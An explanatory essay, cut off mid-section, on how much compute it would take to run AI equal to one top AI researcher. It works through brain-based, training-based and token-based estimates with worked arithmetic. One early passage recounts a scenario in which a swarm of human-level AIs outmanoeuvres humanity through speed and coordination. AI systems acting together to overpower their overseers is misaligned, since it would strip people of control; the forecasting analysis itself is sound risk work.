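# How much compute it takes to do one top AI researcher's work with AI

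## What is being estimated, and for which AI systems

An AI company's research staff design training methods, write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. AI systems already do a good part of this work, and forecasters want to know what happens if they come to do all of it. One input to such a forecast is the compute per researcher, meaning the computing power needed to run enough AI to match the work of one full-time human researcher. People state it in dollars, chips or arithmetic operations per second. Dividing the compute a company can spare by the compute per researcher gives the number of "human-equivalents" the company could run.

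Most published estimates of how many human-equivalents AI could supply are very large. Holden Karnofsky, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden estimated that the compute used to train a model could run tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents for a year. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the figure for a single leading developer at "at least millions of top human researchers", if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems do. The number matters for assessing risk. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* recounts a scenario of Karnofsky's in which a swarm of human-level AIs outmanoeuvres humanity through speed and coordination, although no individual AI is smarter than a person. A few thousand human-equivalents would be too few for that scenario.

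### Does the head count mean anything?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, questioned the large numbers around the end of December 2024. OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December, and o3's answers improved when it used more compute on each problem, a technique called inference scaling. According to a passage that Willison (2024) posted on 23 December, anyone tracking AI progress now had to count "the compute you spend on it once trained" as well as the compute used for training. Greenblatt argued that if a company can buy expert performance this way, the first AIs to outdo the best human experts may be few and expensive. His rough estimate was 20,000 human-equivalents.

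One commenter objected to measuring a model in numbers of humans, because this assumes that its strengths and weaknesses look roughly like a person's. A system that is excellent at running many machine-learning experiments but poor at thinking for a long time about one concept could be worth thousands of people on one project and none on another, which you couldn't tell from a single number. The commenter had in mind a real dispute about which kinds of AI research are easier to automate. Some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, expect that research on making AI more capable will be easier to automate than research on making it safe, because AI's strengths will be uneven in this way.

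Greenblatt replied that he meant AI at least as good as the top human experts at basically everything. Such a system can take over any part of an expert's job, so it makes sense to ask how much compute it takes, on average, to replace one expert. He granted that the number of human-equivalents would still vary by field, but said it would be at least a lower bound.

The first half of this reply holds up, and a little algebra shows why. Split an expert's working week into tasks, with $h_i$ hours on task $i$, and let $c_i$ be the compute that the AI uses to match one expert hour of that task. Replacing the week then costs

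$$\sum_i h_i\,c_i$$

If there is some task that the AI can't do at any price, its $c_i$ has no value and neither does the sum. That is the commenter's case, and for such a system the objection is right. An AI that matches experts everywhere has a finite $c_i$ for every task, so the average exists. (It could still exceed all the compute in the world. Dominance alone puts no cap on cost.)

The lower bound holds because the AI's owner can always copy the way humans divide the work, task by task, and will do something else only if it is better.

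The commenter then argued more precisely that even a system that beats experts everywhere might beat them by 10% at slow conceptual work and by 1000% at work that rewards speed and parallel effort. Greenblatt agreed that this could well happen. Suppose an expert's week contains 20 hours of each kind of work. An AI that is 1.1 times as productive as the expert at the first kind and 11 times as productive at the second would finish the week's work in 18.2 plus 1.8 hours, or 20 hours in total, so it does the work of two experts. The same AI does the work of eleven experts if the project can shift entirely to the second kind of work, but of only 1.1 if only conceptual work is useful. These answers are all consistent with the lower bound of one expert, yet they span a factor of ten, so the bound doesn't show whether AI would speed up one sort of research more than another.

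Dominance also compares only one AI with one expert, so it doesn't follow that ten thousand copies of one model, which presumably share their blind spots, get as much done as ten thousand different people. Chan and colleagues count duplicated effort and the difficulty of splitting valuable research into parallel pieces among the frictions on a growing AI workforce. The bound is therefore reasonable for hours of expert labour supplied, but considerably weaker for research completed.

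The calculated count can also be far below what the owner could really get, because the sum above includes the compute for doing every task at expert standard, even tasks on which the AI needs enormous amounts of compute to reach that standard. A few such tasks can make up most of the total. A sensible owner would leave them to humans for a while, or accept slightly worse work on them. Greenblatt made the related point that, depending on how steeply quality rises with compute, it may be better to run few AIs at top-expert level, or none, and use the compute to do a larger number of tasks less well.

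### Top-expert-dominating AI

Greenblatt had defined his class of systems a little earlier, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. He calls it Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AIs which "strictly dominate top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks". A cognitive task is anything a person could do by remote work. The experts in the comparison may use only AI systems that were available by January 2023. Otherwise, an expert could tie with the newest AI by handing it every task.

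His definition also requires the AI to finish the tasks at least twice as fast as the experts, and at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. He drops both requirements in the exchange, and more or less has to, because he wants to estimate the cost of the first such systems. The system in his rough calculation cost ten times as much as a human, so it would not have met the original definition. From here on, TED-AI means the version without these two requirements.

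Greenblatt first set the cost limit at "2x cheaper" but withdrew it, because once AI outperforms the experts, wages should fall and compute prices should rise until employers hardly care whether they hire humans or AI. In the comments under *A breakdown of AI capability levels*, a reader objected to the replacement limit because human labour isn't obsolete if humans remain five times cheaper at some tasks. The same reader expected AI abilities to stay uneven, so an AI that only just meets the limit on its weakest task would be far beyond human level on most others. This is the same as the 10%-and-1000% point, and if it is right, the lower bound will usually be well below the true value.

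Another reader worried that if TED-AI has to beat experienced workers on its first day in their jobs, the milestone could arrive long after AI has passed humans at everything that matters. For example, an engineer in the chip supply chain may have years of experience with one particular operation, and an AI might need a month of that engineer's help before it could take over. Greenblatt answered that he now uses the term to mean that "you'd strictly prefer to hire the AI over any human expert", setting aside narrow experience specific to the job.

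He has also said that full automation of AI research is probably a lower bar than TED-AI, which requires fixing every deficiency relative to humans, including in vision. Estimating the compute needed to do one AI researcher's work requires only an AI that dominates at the tasks of AI research, and the dominance argument applies equally well to that shorter list.

Other forecasters have adopted the term with changes. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines a TED-AI as an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". This definition includes no speed requirement and no ratio to human wages. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the term as its definition of AGI, artificial general intelligence. A footnote to the 2025 model gives a test for what "virtually" covers. Given the resources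 of a large tech company and three months to prepare, the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It needn't do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

An AI worker may therefore use, on average, at most half of US AI compute divided by a tenth of the number of US remote jobs. This limit is loose, and the group sets much tighter ones for research. Its "superhuman AI researcher", an AI whose judgement about what to investigate matches that of the best human researcher, has to do the job with 1% of the company's compute. Its "automated coder" gets 5%. Anyone who combines an arrival date from this model with a separate estimate of compute per researcher should check that the two are compatible, because a system that needed half the company's compute to replace the research staff would not have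 reached the milestone.

### Compute, tokens and chips

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. The H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Newer chips are faster, so analysts describe a mixed fleet in H100-equivalents, counting a chip with twice the throughput as two H100s. Real workloads reach only part of the peak. If an estimate divides a figure based on peak performance by one based on realistic performance, or the reverse, it will be off by the ratio between the two performance levels.

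AI companies use their chips for three purposes that matter here. Training compute is used to create a model. Inference compute is used to run it, including when an AI worker reads, thinks and writes. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, for instance by training many small models to see whether a new method helps, and both human and AI researchers need it. The chips are largely interchangeable between these uses, so the inference compute available for AI workers depends partly on how managers allocate them.

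Language models read and write in tokens, units of text about the length of a short word. For each token, a model performs roughly two FLOP per parameter in use (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An H100 running at peak could process 5,000 tokens a second for this model, though in practice it would process fewer. An estimate of the tokens in a researcher's working day can be converted to FLOP using the parameter count, or to dollars using the prices AI companies charge for tokens.

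### The basic calculation

Every head count in this literature is some version of one identity:

$$\text{human-equivalents} = \frac{\text{inference compute available}}{\text{compute used by one running copy}} \times \text{human working hours covered per AI hour}$$

The fraction is the number of copies that can run at once. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord calls this number a key parameter for AI governance and notes that inference scaling directly affects it. If each copy needs a hundred times as much compute, a company can run a hundredth as many.

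The last term turns copies into people, and it has two parts. One is speed: a copy that does two hours of expert work in each hour of clock time counts double. The other is the length of the working week. An AI can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so one copy at human speed covers

$$168 / 40 = 4.2$$

employees. Annual figures give nearly the same answer. A year has 8,760 hours, and someone who works 8 hours a day, 5 days a week, 50 weeks a year puts in 2,000 of them, a ratio of 4.4. Estimators generally round to four.

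*How much is 1.8 million years of work?* applies this conversion to a prediction by the forecaster Jacob Steinhardt that a large model of 2030 would be able to do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. Since 2.4 months is a fifth of a year, this is the output of 9 million people working nonstop. At 2,000 hours a year, the same work would take around 40 million people, more than all the software engineers in the world on the post's figures. Because the two counts differ so much, it is worth checking whether a published "year of work" means 8,760 hours or 2,000.

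The factor of 4.2 is approximate. A commenter on that post thought that people are unproductive for about a quarter of their working hours, which would raise it to 5.6. A 60-hour working week would lower it to 2.8. The factor also assumes that the chips are busy with research at night and at weekends. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about the compute per copy, which can be several powers of ten.

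### Choices that change the answer

The identity doesn't specify which researcher to use as the unit. TED-AI matches the top experts by definition, so the natural unit is one top researcher, but most of a company's staff are not top researchers. The AI Futures forecasters estimate the gap in one skill, research taste, meaning skill at picking directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their central estimates all have a top researcher getting around four times as much value from each chosen experiment as a median one. These estimates cover only taste, so it would be a mistake to multiply a whole head count by four, but they give a sense of the size of the gap.

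Test scores also support this. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places people and AI models on one scale of performance on technical benchmarks. The average human scores 0.55, a domain expert 2.54 and a top performer 4.53, so top performers are as far above domain experts as domain experts are above the average person. By the same analysis, AI models passed domain experts in 2025 and should reach top performers around October 2027. One commenter replied that in some sense this clearly can't be true, because domain experts still have jobs. The objection seems fair, since a model that beats experts on benchmark questions may still fail at parts of their job, and the sum over tasks would then be missing those parts. The word "top" also needs a definition. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of a pneumonia-detection model that beat three of four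 radiologists, and asks what we should call an AI that outperforms every radiologist except one savant.

An estimator also has to choose between average and marginal cost. Greenblatt asks for the average, which is the compute needed to replace one expert across the whole job. A manager deciding whether to add another thousand AI workers cares about the marginal cost. This can be lower than the average if the new workers take only the easy tasks, and higher if the easy tasks have run out or rival companies have bid up the price of chips.

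A comparison with human wages has to be in dollars, but the dollar cost of a fixed amount of computation falls as hardware improves and may jump if demand for AI labour takes off. For his own cost limit, Greenblatt suggested holding wages and compute prices at the levels that earlier trends predict, leaving out the effect of AI on the labour market. FLOP/s and H100-equivalents avoid this problem and suit a comparison with the chips a company owns. However, better software lets the same chip do more AI work, so a figure in FLOP/s needs a date as much as a figure in dollars does.

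The cost of experiment compute should be included when estimating what a working AI researcher costs the company, and it may be the larger part of the total. It should be left out when estimating only the cost of replacing a researcher's labour, because the human ran experiments too. In the AI Futures Model, experiment compute is a separate input to progress. Chan and colleagues want governments to learn from companies how they divide research spending among humans, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which suggests that little of this information is public.

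*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, reports its results both against the output tokens of the agent in the researcher's role and against total spending, which includes a coding agent, a liaison agent, monitors and compute. In one comparison, having Claude Opus 5.0 use more inference than usual raised total spending by 53% and compute efficiency by a factor of 1.38. The 95% confidence interval for that factor is 0.86 to 2.18, so efficiency may not have improved.

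### An invented example

Suppose a company has 500,000 H100-equivalents and uses a fifth of them, 100,000, to run AI researchers. Each copy of its TED-AI works at human speed and uses 10 H100-equivalents while running, so the company can run 10,000 copies at once. Multiplying by 4.2 gives 42,000 human-equivalents, each needing about 2.4 H100-equivalents, or 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at peak. At $2 per H100-hour, that costs about $42,000 per human-equivalent per year.

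Calculating from annual costs gives about the same answer. The chips cost $1.75 billion a year, and 2,000 hours of work by one copy cost $40,000, which makes 43,800 researcher-years. The small difference comes from the two weeks of holiday. This figure already includes the factor of four, because it divides the cost of running the chips for 8,760 hours by the cost of 2,000 hours of work. Multiplying by four again would give 175,000 researchers, which is wrong.

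The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the chips alone.

| Assumption | Human-equivalents | H100-equivalents per researcher | Cost per researcher per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 42,000 | 2.4 | $42,000 |
| The unit is a median researcher, worth a quarter of a top one | 168,000 | 0.6 | $10,000 |
| A tenth of the work needs 100 times the compute | 3,900 | 26 | $455,000 |
| Each researcher also needs 20 H100-equivalents for experiments, from the same pool | 4,500 | 22 | $392,000 |

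The highest count is more than forty times the lowest. In the third row, the average copy uses 109 H100-equivalents, although nine-tenths of the work still needs only 10. If the company can leave the hard tenth to its human staff, its marginal cost falls back to the figure in the first row, and the cost of full replacement is of little use in deciding what to do next. A real company could look up how many chips it has and the price of an hour on one, but not the 10 H100-equivalents per copy, because nobody has yet run a TED-AI.

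## Estimates from the human brain and from training compute

Forecasters estimated the compute per copy long before any AI agent had done enough research for them to measure it. Some based their estimates on the human brain, which does a researcher's work on about 20 watts and whose cells neuroscientists can count. Others started from the compute used to train a model, which roughly determines both the model's size and how much hardware its owner has available to run it. The counts of hundreds of thousands or hundreds of millions of copies come from these two methods.

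### Carlsmith's four ways of measuring a brain

Joseph Carlsmith applied the brain method in detail for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can. He published the full version as *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and a shorter account as *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

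Carlsmith puts most weight on counting the brain's signals, which he calls the mechanistic method. Neurons send each other electrical spikes across connections called synapses. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The simplest models of how a spike affects the receiving neuron need 1 FLOP, and the rest is a margin for complications. He also budgets 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which gives the same total range.

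Synapses also change as a person learns, chemicals diffuse between cells, and cells other than neurons send signals. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning fits within the same range and that the other signals add little compute, because they tend to be slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. He acknowledges that this could be wrong. One group of neuroscientists built a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and modelling a whole brain with that much compute per neuron might take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

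Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations a second, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by a measure such as mass, neurons or energy. Scaling up from newer neural-network models of the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He then guesses what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more compute a truly human-level classifier would need. These guesses, which he calls "very made-up", give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

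The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Under this limit, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The compute needed to match the brain could be higher, because the brain may not work through operations that resemble FLOP, but several experts were confident that it is far lower.

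Carlsmith only briefly discusses the communication method, which compares how fast brains and computers move information. He mentions two such comparisons but vetted neither. One suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and the other suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. One H100 provides 10^15 FLOP/s at peak, so 10^21 would take a million of them. The company in the invented example, with 100,000 H100-equivalents for AI researchers, could run 100,000 copies at the lower figure, or 420,000 human-equivalents, but couldn't run even one copy at the higher figure.

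### Byrnes's case for 10^14

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argues for a lower estimate than Carlsmith's in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks Carlsmith was too cautious in two places. He estimates that 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses each second, and he is comfortable with 1 FLOP per spike because, on some plausible accounts, a synapse contributes the equivalent of a few simple logical operations. That gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s.

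He regards even this as conservative. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor while the simulated calculator multiplies them, and the second way is slower by orders of magnitude. Simulating neurons in order to get intelligence would be similarly wasteful for anyone who understood what the neurons were computing. Byrnes would take off another factor of perhaps 100 for this, though he says he is stating it without justification. He gave 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 would be enough to run human-level AI at human speed. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a similar question, about 3,000 times his figure. (They had an easier standard of "human-level" in mind, as he points out. His own is the ability to do science like John von Neumann.)

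One commenter objected that a graphics chip reaches its advertised speed only on dense grids of numbers, whereas most possible connections in the brain don't exist. Running the brain's circuit on such a chip would mean multiplying many zeros, which the commenter estimated would raise the requirement to about 10^17 FLOP/s. Fetching the numbers from memory would be another bottleneck, and the commenter thought overcoming it might take a hundred gaming cards. Byrnes replied that a programmer has no reason to copy the wiring. He also thinks the brain stores far less than its size suggests, perhaps 100 billion bits of learned information in 100 trillion synapses.

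I find it hard to see how either side could win this without knowing the brain's algorithm.

Byrnes's figure assumes that people know how to build the AI and have already spent a few years making it efficient. He is confident that this will take important new ideas. He accepts that a scaled-up language model might pass an easier test of human-level ability by brute force, and that such a model might be huge.

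### Enough in principle

Carlsmith illustrates the limits of the brain method by comparing it to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs from the only existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough. But a cleverer design might need far fewer, and having enough bricks doesn't mean you know how to build a bridge.

A trained AI system can use less compute than the brain or more. It could use less because the brain didn't evolve to do AI research, and evolution had to fit it inside a skull, feed it and build it from slow cells. Byrnes quotes a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that superhuman chess needs a network much smaller than an insect's brain. Some parts of research may turn out to be similar. An AI system could also use more compute than the brain, because AI companies adjust billions of parameters by trial and error until the model performs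 well, and nothing in that process steers towards the brain's efficiency. Carlsmith's estimate could therefore be correct even if the first TED-AI used a thousand times as much compute as the brain.

The brain method therefore shows that expert-level AI could probably run on little compute, which helps in estimating how much it will need after years of improvement. To estimate the compute needed for the first such systems, it makes more sense to start from models that companies actually train.

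### From a training run to a number of copies

A language model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ FLOP to generate one token. Training on one token takes about three times as much, or $6N$ FLOP, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much compute as running the model forward.

How many tokens should the model train on? In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found, with a model named Chinchilla, that a fixed training budget goes furthest at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with $N$ parameters then trains on $20N$ tokens, and the whole run takes

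$$C = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

If the run lasts $T$ seconds, the hardware does $120N^2/T$ FLOP each second. Once training is over, the company can use the same hardware to generate text, at $2N$ FLOP per token:

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{120N^2/T}{2N} = \frac{60N}{T}$$

Surprisingly, $N$ is in the numerator of this formula. A model ten times larger takes ten times the compute per token to run and a hundred times the compute to train, so a company that can train it in the same time must own enough hardware to produce ten times as many tokens.

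Tom Davidson, who worked at Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to GPT-4 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. An outside estimate put its training compute at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Solving $120N^2 = 3 \times 10^{25}$ gives 5 × 10^11 parameters, hence 10^12 FLOP per token. Davidson assumed that training took four months, or about 10^7 seconds, which implies hardware doing 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, that hardware could process 3 million tokens a second. OpenAI could therefore have run GPT-4 on 300,000 tasks at once, at ten tokens a second each. One stored copy of the parameters can serve many tasks in parallel, so it doesn't matter that the hardware couldn't hold 300,000 copies in memory.

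Davidson then imagined a GPT-5 with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and a GPT-6 scaled up again. The same calculation gives 3 million parallel tasks for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. If GPT-6 were as good at AI research as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research workforce would grow from hundreds to tens of millions, a factor of 100,000. The copies would work around the clock, so measuring them in 40-hour weeks would multiply their number by another 4.2.

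At ten tokens a second, a copy of GPT-4 uses 10^13 FLOP/s, a hundredth of an H100's peak. A copy of the imagined GPT-6 uses a hundred times as much, 10^15 FLOP/s, which is one H100 at peak and also Carlsmith's figure for the brain. The number of copies OpenAI could run still rises because, under Davidson's assumptions, it would by then have hardware doing 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, equal to 30 million H100s at peak. A company with a GPT-6-sized model and only 100,000 H100-equivalents could run 100,000 copies.

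### Finnveden's lower bound

In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Lukas Finnveden, also then at Open Philanthropy, asked more generally how many tokens per second the world could generate with the first human-level model, whatever its size.

He started from an estimate that the world's AI chips could do 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and supposed that people would want to run human-level AI on at least a quarter of them, or 10^21 FLOP/s. Training on that much hardware for a year would take 3 × 10^28 FLOP. He doubled the usual cost per token, to 4 FLOP per parameter, because chips reach only about half their peak speed, so his version of the training formula is $240N^2$. This gives a model of 1.1 × 10^13 parameters, and the same hardware could then generate about 23 million tokens a second. (The last line of his calculation prints 1.6 × 10^13 parameters, which would give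 only 16 million. The 23 million matches the 1.1 × 10^13 he had just derived.)

He calls this a rough lower bound. If the first human-level model takes more compute to train than in this estimate, the training hardware alone will produce more than 23 million tokens a second, by the formula above. If it takes less, the model is smaller and each token takes less compute, so a quarter of the world's chips will also produce more than 23 million. Output is lowest when the training run uses exactly the hardware that people would later want for running the model.

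The bound depends on models continuing to learn as inefficiently as they do now. With $m$ training tokens per parameter instead of 20, the number of tokens a second from a given training run grows with the square root of $m$, so a method that learned as much from a hundredth of the data would cut that number to a tenth. People are the extreme case. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* notes that raising a child into a working engineer takes about 20 years of running one brain, so the compute used to "train" an engineer could run that engineer for about 20 years. For AI, extrapolating from language models gives a ratio of training compute to running compute about seven orders of magnitude higher.

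### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions

The higher ratio comes from Holden Karnofsky, who published it in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors, which uses brain estimates like Carlsmith's to forecast the compute needed for training. Karnofsky supposed that an AI able to do more or less any intellectual task a person can do arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 FLOP to train and takes 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Then

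$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

Whoever trained the AI could use the same amount of compute again to run several hundred million copies for a year each. He compares this with 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Since the copies never sleep, they would do about as much work as 1.3 billion people working full-time.

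Karnofsky estimated the compute needed to run each copy from the human brain, so his calculation doesn't involve tokens. His figure of 10^14 FLOP/s is a tenth of the central estimate in Bio Anchors. It is also hard to reconcile with the Chinchilla rule, under which 10^30 FLOP would train a model of about 9 × 10^13 parameters that needs 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP for every token. At 10^14 FLOP/s, each copy would produce roughly one token every two seconds. If the copies ran at Davidson's ten tokens a second, the same compute would support 17 million of them for a year, not 300 million.

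That is still a very large workforce, but the factor of 18 comes entirely from different assumptions about how fast a copy has to "think" to count as one person, and neither author measured that speed.

### How much expert thought is in a token?

Every estimate based on tokens requires converting tokens into human work. Davidson sets the conversion by definition, calling an AI expert-level if each forward pass, the computation that produces one token, yields as much useful output as 0.1 seconds of an expert's thought. He acknowledges that many weaker AIs might reach expert-level results by working together and thinking for much longer than a person would, but his definition excludes such systems.

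It could still be a TED-AI, since that term doesn't limit the number of tokens used. So Davidson's count doesn't apply to TED-AI unless someone separately shows that the exchange rate holds. The table gives the number of copies, working nonstop, at other exchange rates.

| Expert thought per token | On GPT-4's training hardware (3 million tokens a second) | On a quarter of the world's AI chips (23 million tokens a second) |
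|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 million | 23 million |
| 0.1 seconds (Davidson) | 300,000 | 2.3 million |
| 0.01 seconds | 30,000 | 230,000 |
| 0.001 seconds | 3,000 | 23,000 |

The higher rows have some intuitive support, because a person's inner speech is only a small part of the thinking that produces it. An expert may look at a graph and see at once that the experiment has a bug, while a model has to write out several paragraphs of possibilities first. Ten tokens a second would still be a lot of thought if the AI chose every word as well as an expert does, since it is faster than people normally read, which Finnveden puts at about five words a second.

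Finnveden expects the exchange rate between tokens and researchers' thought to be poor at first, because he estimates that so many tokens will be available. If 23,000 AI researchers are at work at a given moment, his 23 million tokens a second could match all of them even if each token were worth only a thousandth of a second of a researcher's thought. He therefore expects AI to overtake people at AI research while its individual tokens are still far from expert quality, by thinking for a long time, splitting tasks into small pieces, or generating many solutions and picking the best.

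The argument works only if quantity can make up for quality, as he says in a footnote. If it can't, people will keep doing most AI research until a model is good enough, and AI will then overtake them by a huge margin. In that case, the upper rows of the table could be about right when the first TED-AI arrives. If quantity can make up for quality, as inference scaling suggests, the first TED-AI is likely to belong in the lower rows, which is the main objection to the older counts.

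### What has changed since

Davidson and Finnveden both assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. Developers now commonly train on far more, because a smaller model that has seen more text is cheaper to run for millions of users. Using GPT-4's 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train at 500 tokens per parameter would produce a model with 10^11 parameters instead of 5 × 10^11. Each token would take a fifth as much compute to generate, so the training hardware could generate 15 million tokens a second instead of 3 million. The model would probably be somewhat worse than one trained at the Chinchilla ratio with the same compute, so the number of copies of equal quality would rise by less than a factor of five.

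Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture-of-experts. GPT-4 is reportedly one of them. If it has 1.76 trillion parameters and uses about a tenth of them for each token, as unconfirmed figures suggest, a token takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, and Davidson's estimate of 300,000 tasks rises to about 850,000.

Reasoning models raise the estimated number of copies in one way and lower it in another. Companies train them partly by letting them attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed, which adds to training compute without making the model bigger. Finnveden's formula includes a term for this kind of training, which raises the number of tokens per second that the training hardware can later produce. But a reasoning model also writes much more before it answers. If it uses a hundred tokens where Davidson allowed for one, the hardware can run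 only a twentieth as many copies, even if each token takes a fifth of the compute. The $2N$ rule also leaves out the extra demands of long texts. The model has to refer back to everything it has read and written so far, and keeping all of it in memory reduces the number of tasks a chip can serve at once.

A commenter on *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* gave an early hint of how many tokens AI actually needs to match human work. A then-leading system on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs, used a median of 2.6 million tokens per fix. At Davidson's rate, that would be 72 hours of expert thought, although many of those tokens may be text the system read, which takes less compute than writing it.

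## Estimates from the tokens and money AI agents use

AI agents are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. They now do enough programming and research that people can count the tokens they use on it, so an estimator no longer has to guess how much expert thought a token contains. The calculation is one division:

$$\text{human-equivalents} = \frac{\text{tokens a developer can generate in a day}}{\text{tokens that stand for one researcher-day}}$$

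The chips run 24 hours a day and the researcher works eight, so each nonstop copy already counts as three people in the result. Multiplying that three by 7/5, because the chips also run on weekends, gives the full factor of 4.2.

### Epoch AI's seven million

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) of the research institute Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI and its model GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. The researchers assumed that these chips reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which gives about 10^25 FLOP a day. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5, so they guessed that it uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, or 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. The fleet could then generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

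They also estimated the tokens from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Use through OpenAI's API, its paid interface for software, might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Google's models processed around 35 trillion tokens a day, but Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) notes that Google's totals very likely include the text its models read as well as the text they write. The article assumes that Google's models read eight tokens for each one they write. At that ratio, only about 4 trillion of the 35 trillion tokens would be written ones.

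Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in a human workday in two ways. The first starts from the speed at which people think, around 380 words a minute. That comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, or eight a second, close to the ten that Davidson assumed. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. The second uses software tasks that METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day corresponds to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI arrived at a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

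Seven million is near the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so the thinking-speed estimate can't have moved the median much. But according to the version of the article's summary line preserved in Denain and colleagues' abstract, OpenAI could deploy "tens of millions" of digital workers. The article also describes a brain-based estimate of 100,000 workers as around 500 times smaller than its own, although 7 million is only 70 times as large. A result of about 50 million would fit both statements. Perhaps the authors lowered their estimate late and missed these two places, but the calculation supports 7 million.

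Even the factor of 70 is too large, because the brain-based figure counts copies that run nonstop. If each copy covers three eight-hour shifts a day, the figure rises to about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of 7 million.

Dividing 480,000 H100-equivalents by 7 million workers gives 0.07 of a chip per worker. At $2 per H100-hour, a digital worker would cost about $3.30 a day. The cost is this low partly because the estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI acknowledges this, and says people can do many tasks that current AI fails at no matter how much inference compute it uses.

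In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to its *Our latest work*. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the top two on its capabilities index. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional's work on 15.8% of freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video.

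But OpenAI's hardware has grown. Epoch AI later estimated that the company used at least around 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, when the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. That would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice the total used to calculate the 7 million.

### Chan and colleagues' twenty million

In their supplementary material, Chan and colleagues followed Epoch AI's method with rounder numbers. They took OpenAI's capacity to be about 10^13 tokens a day and a researcher-day to be 5 × 10^5 tokens:

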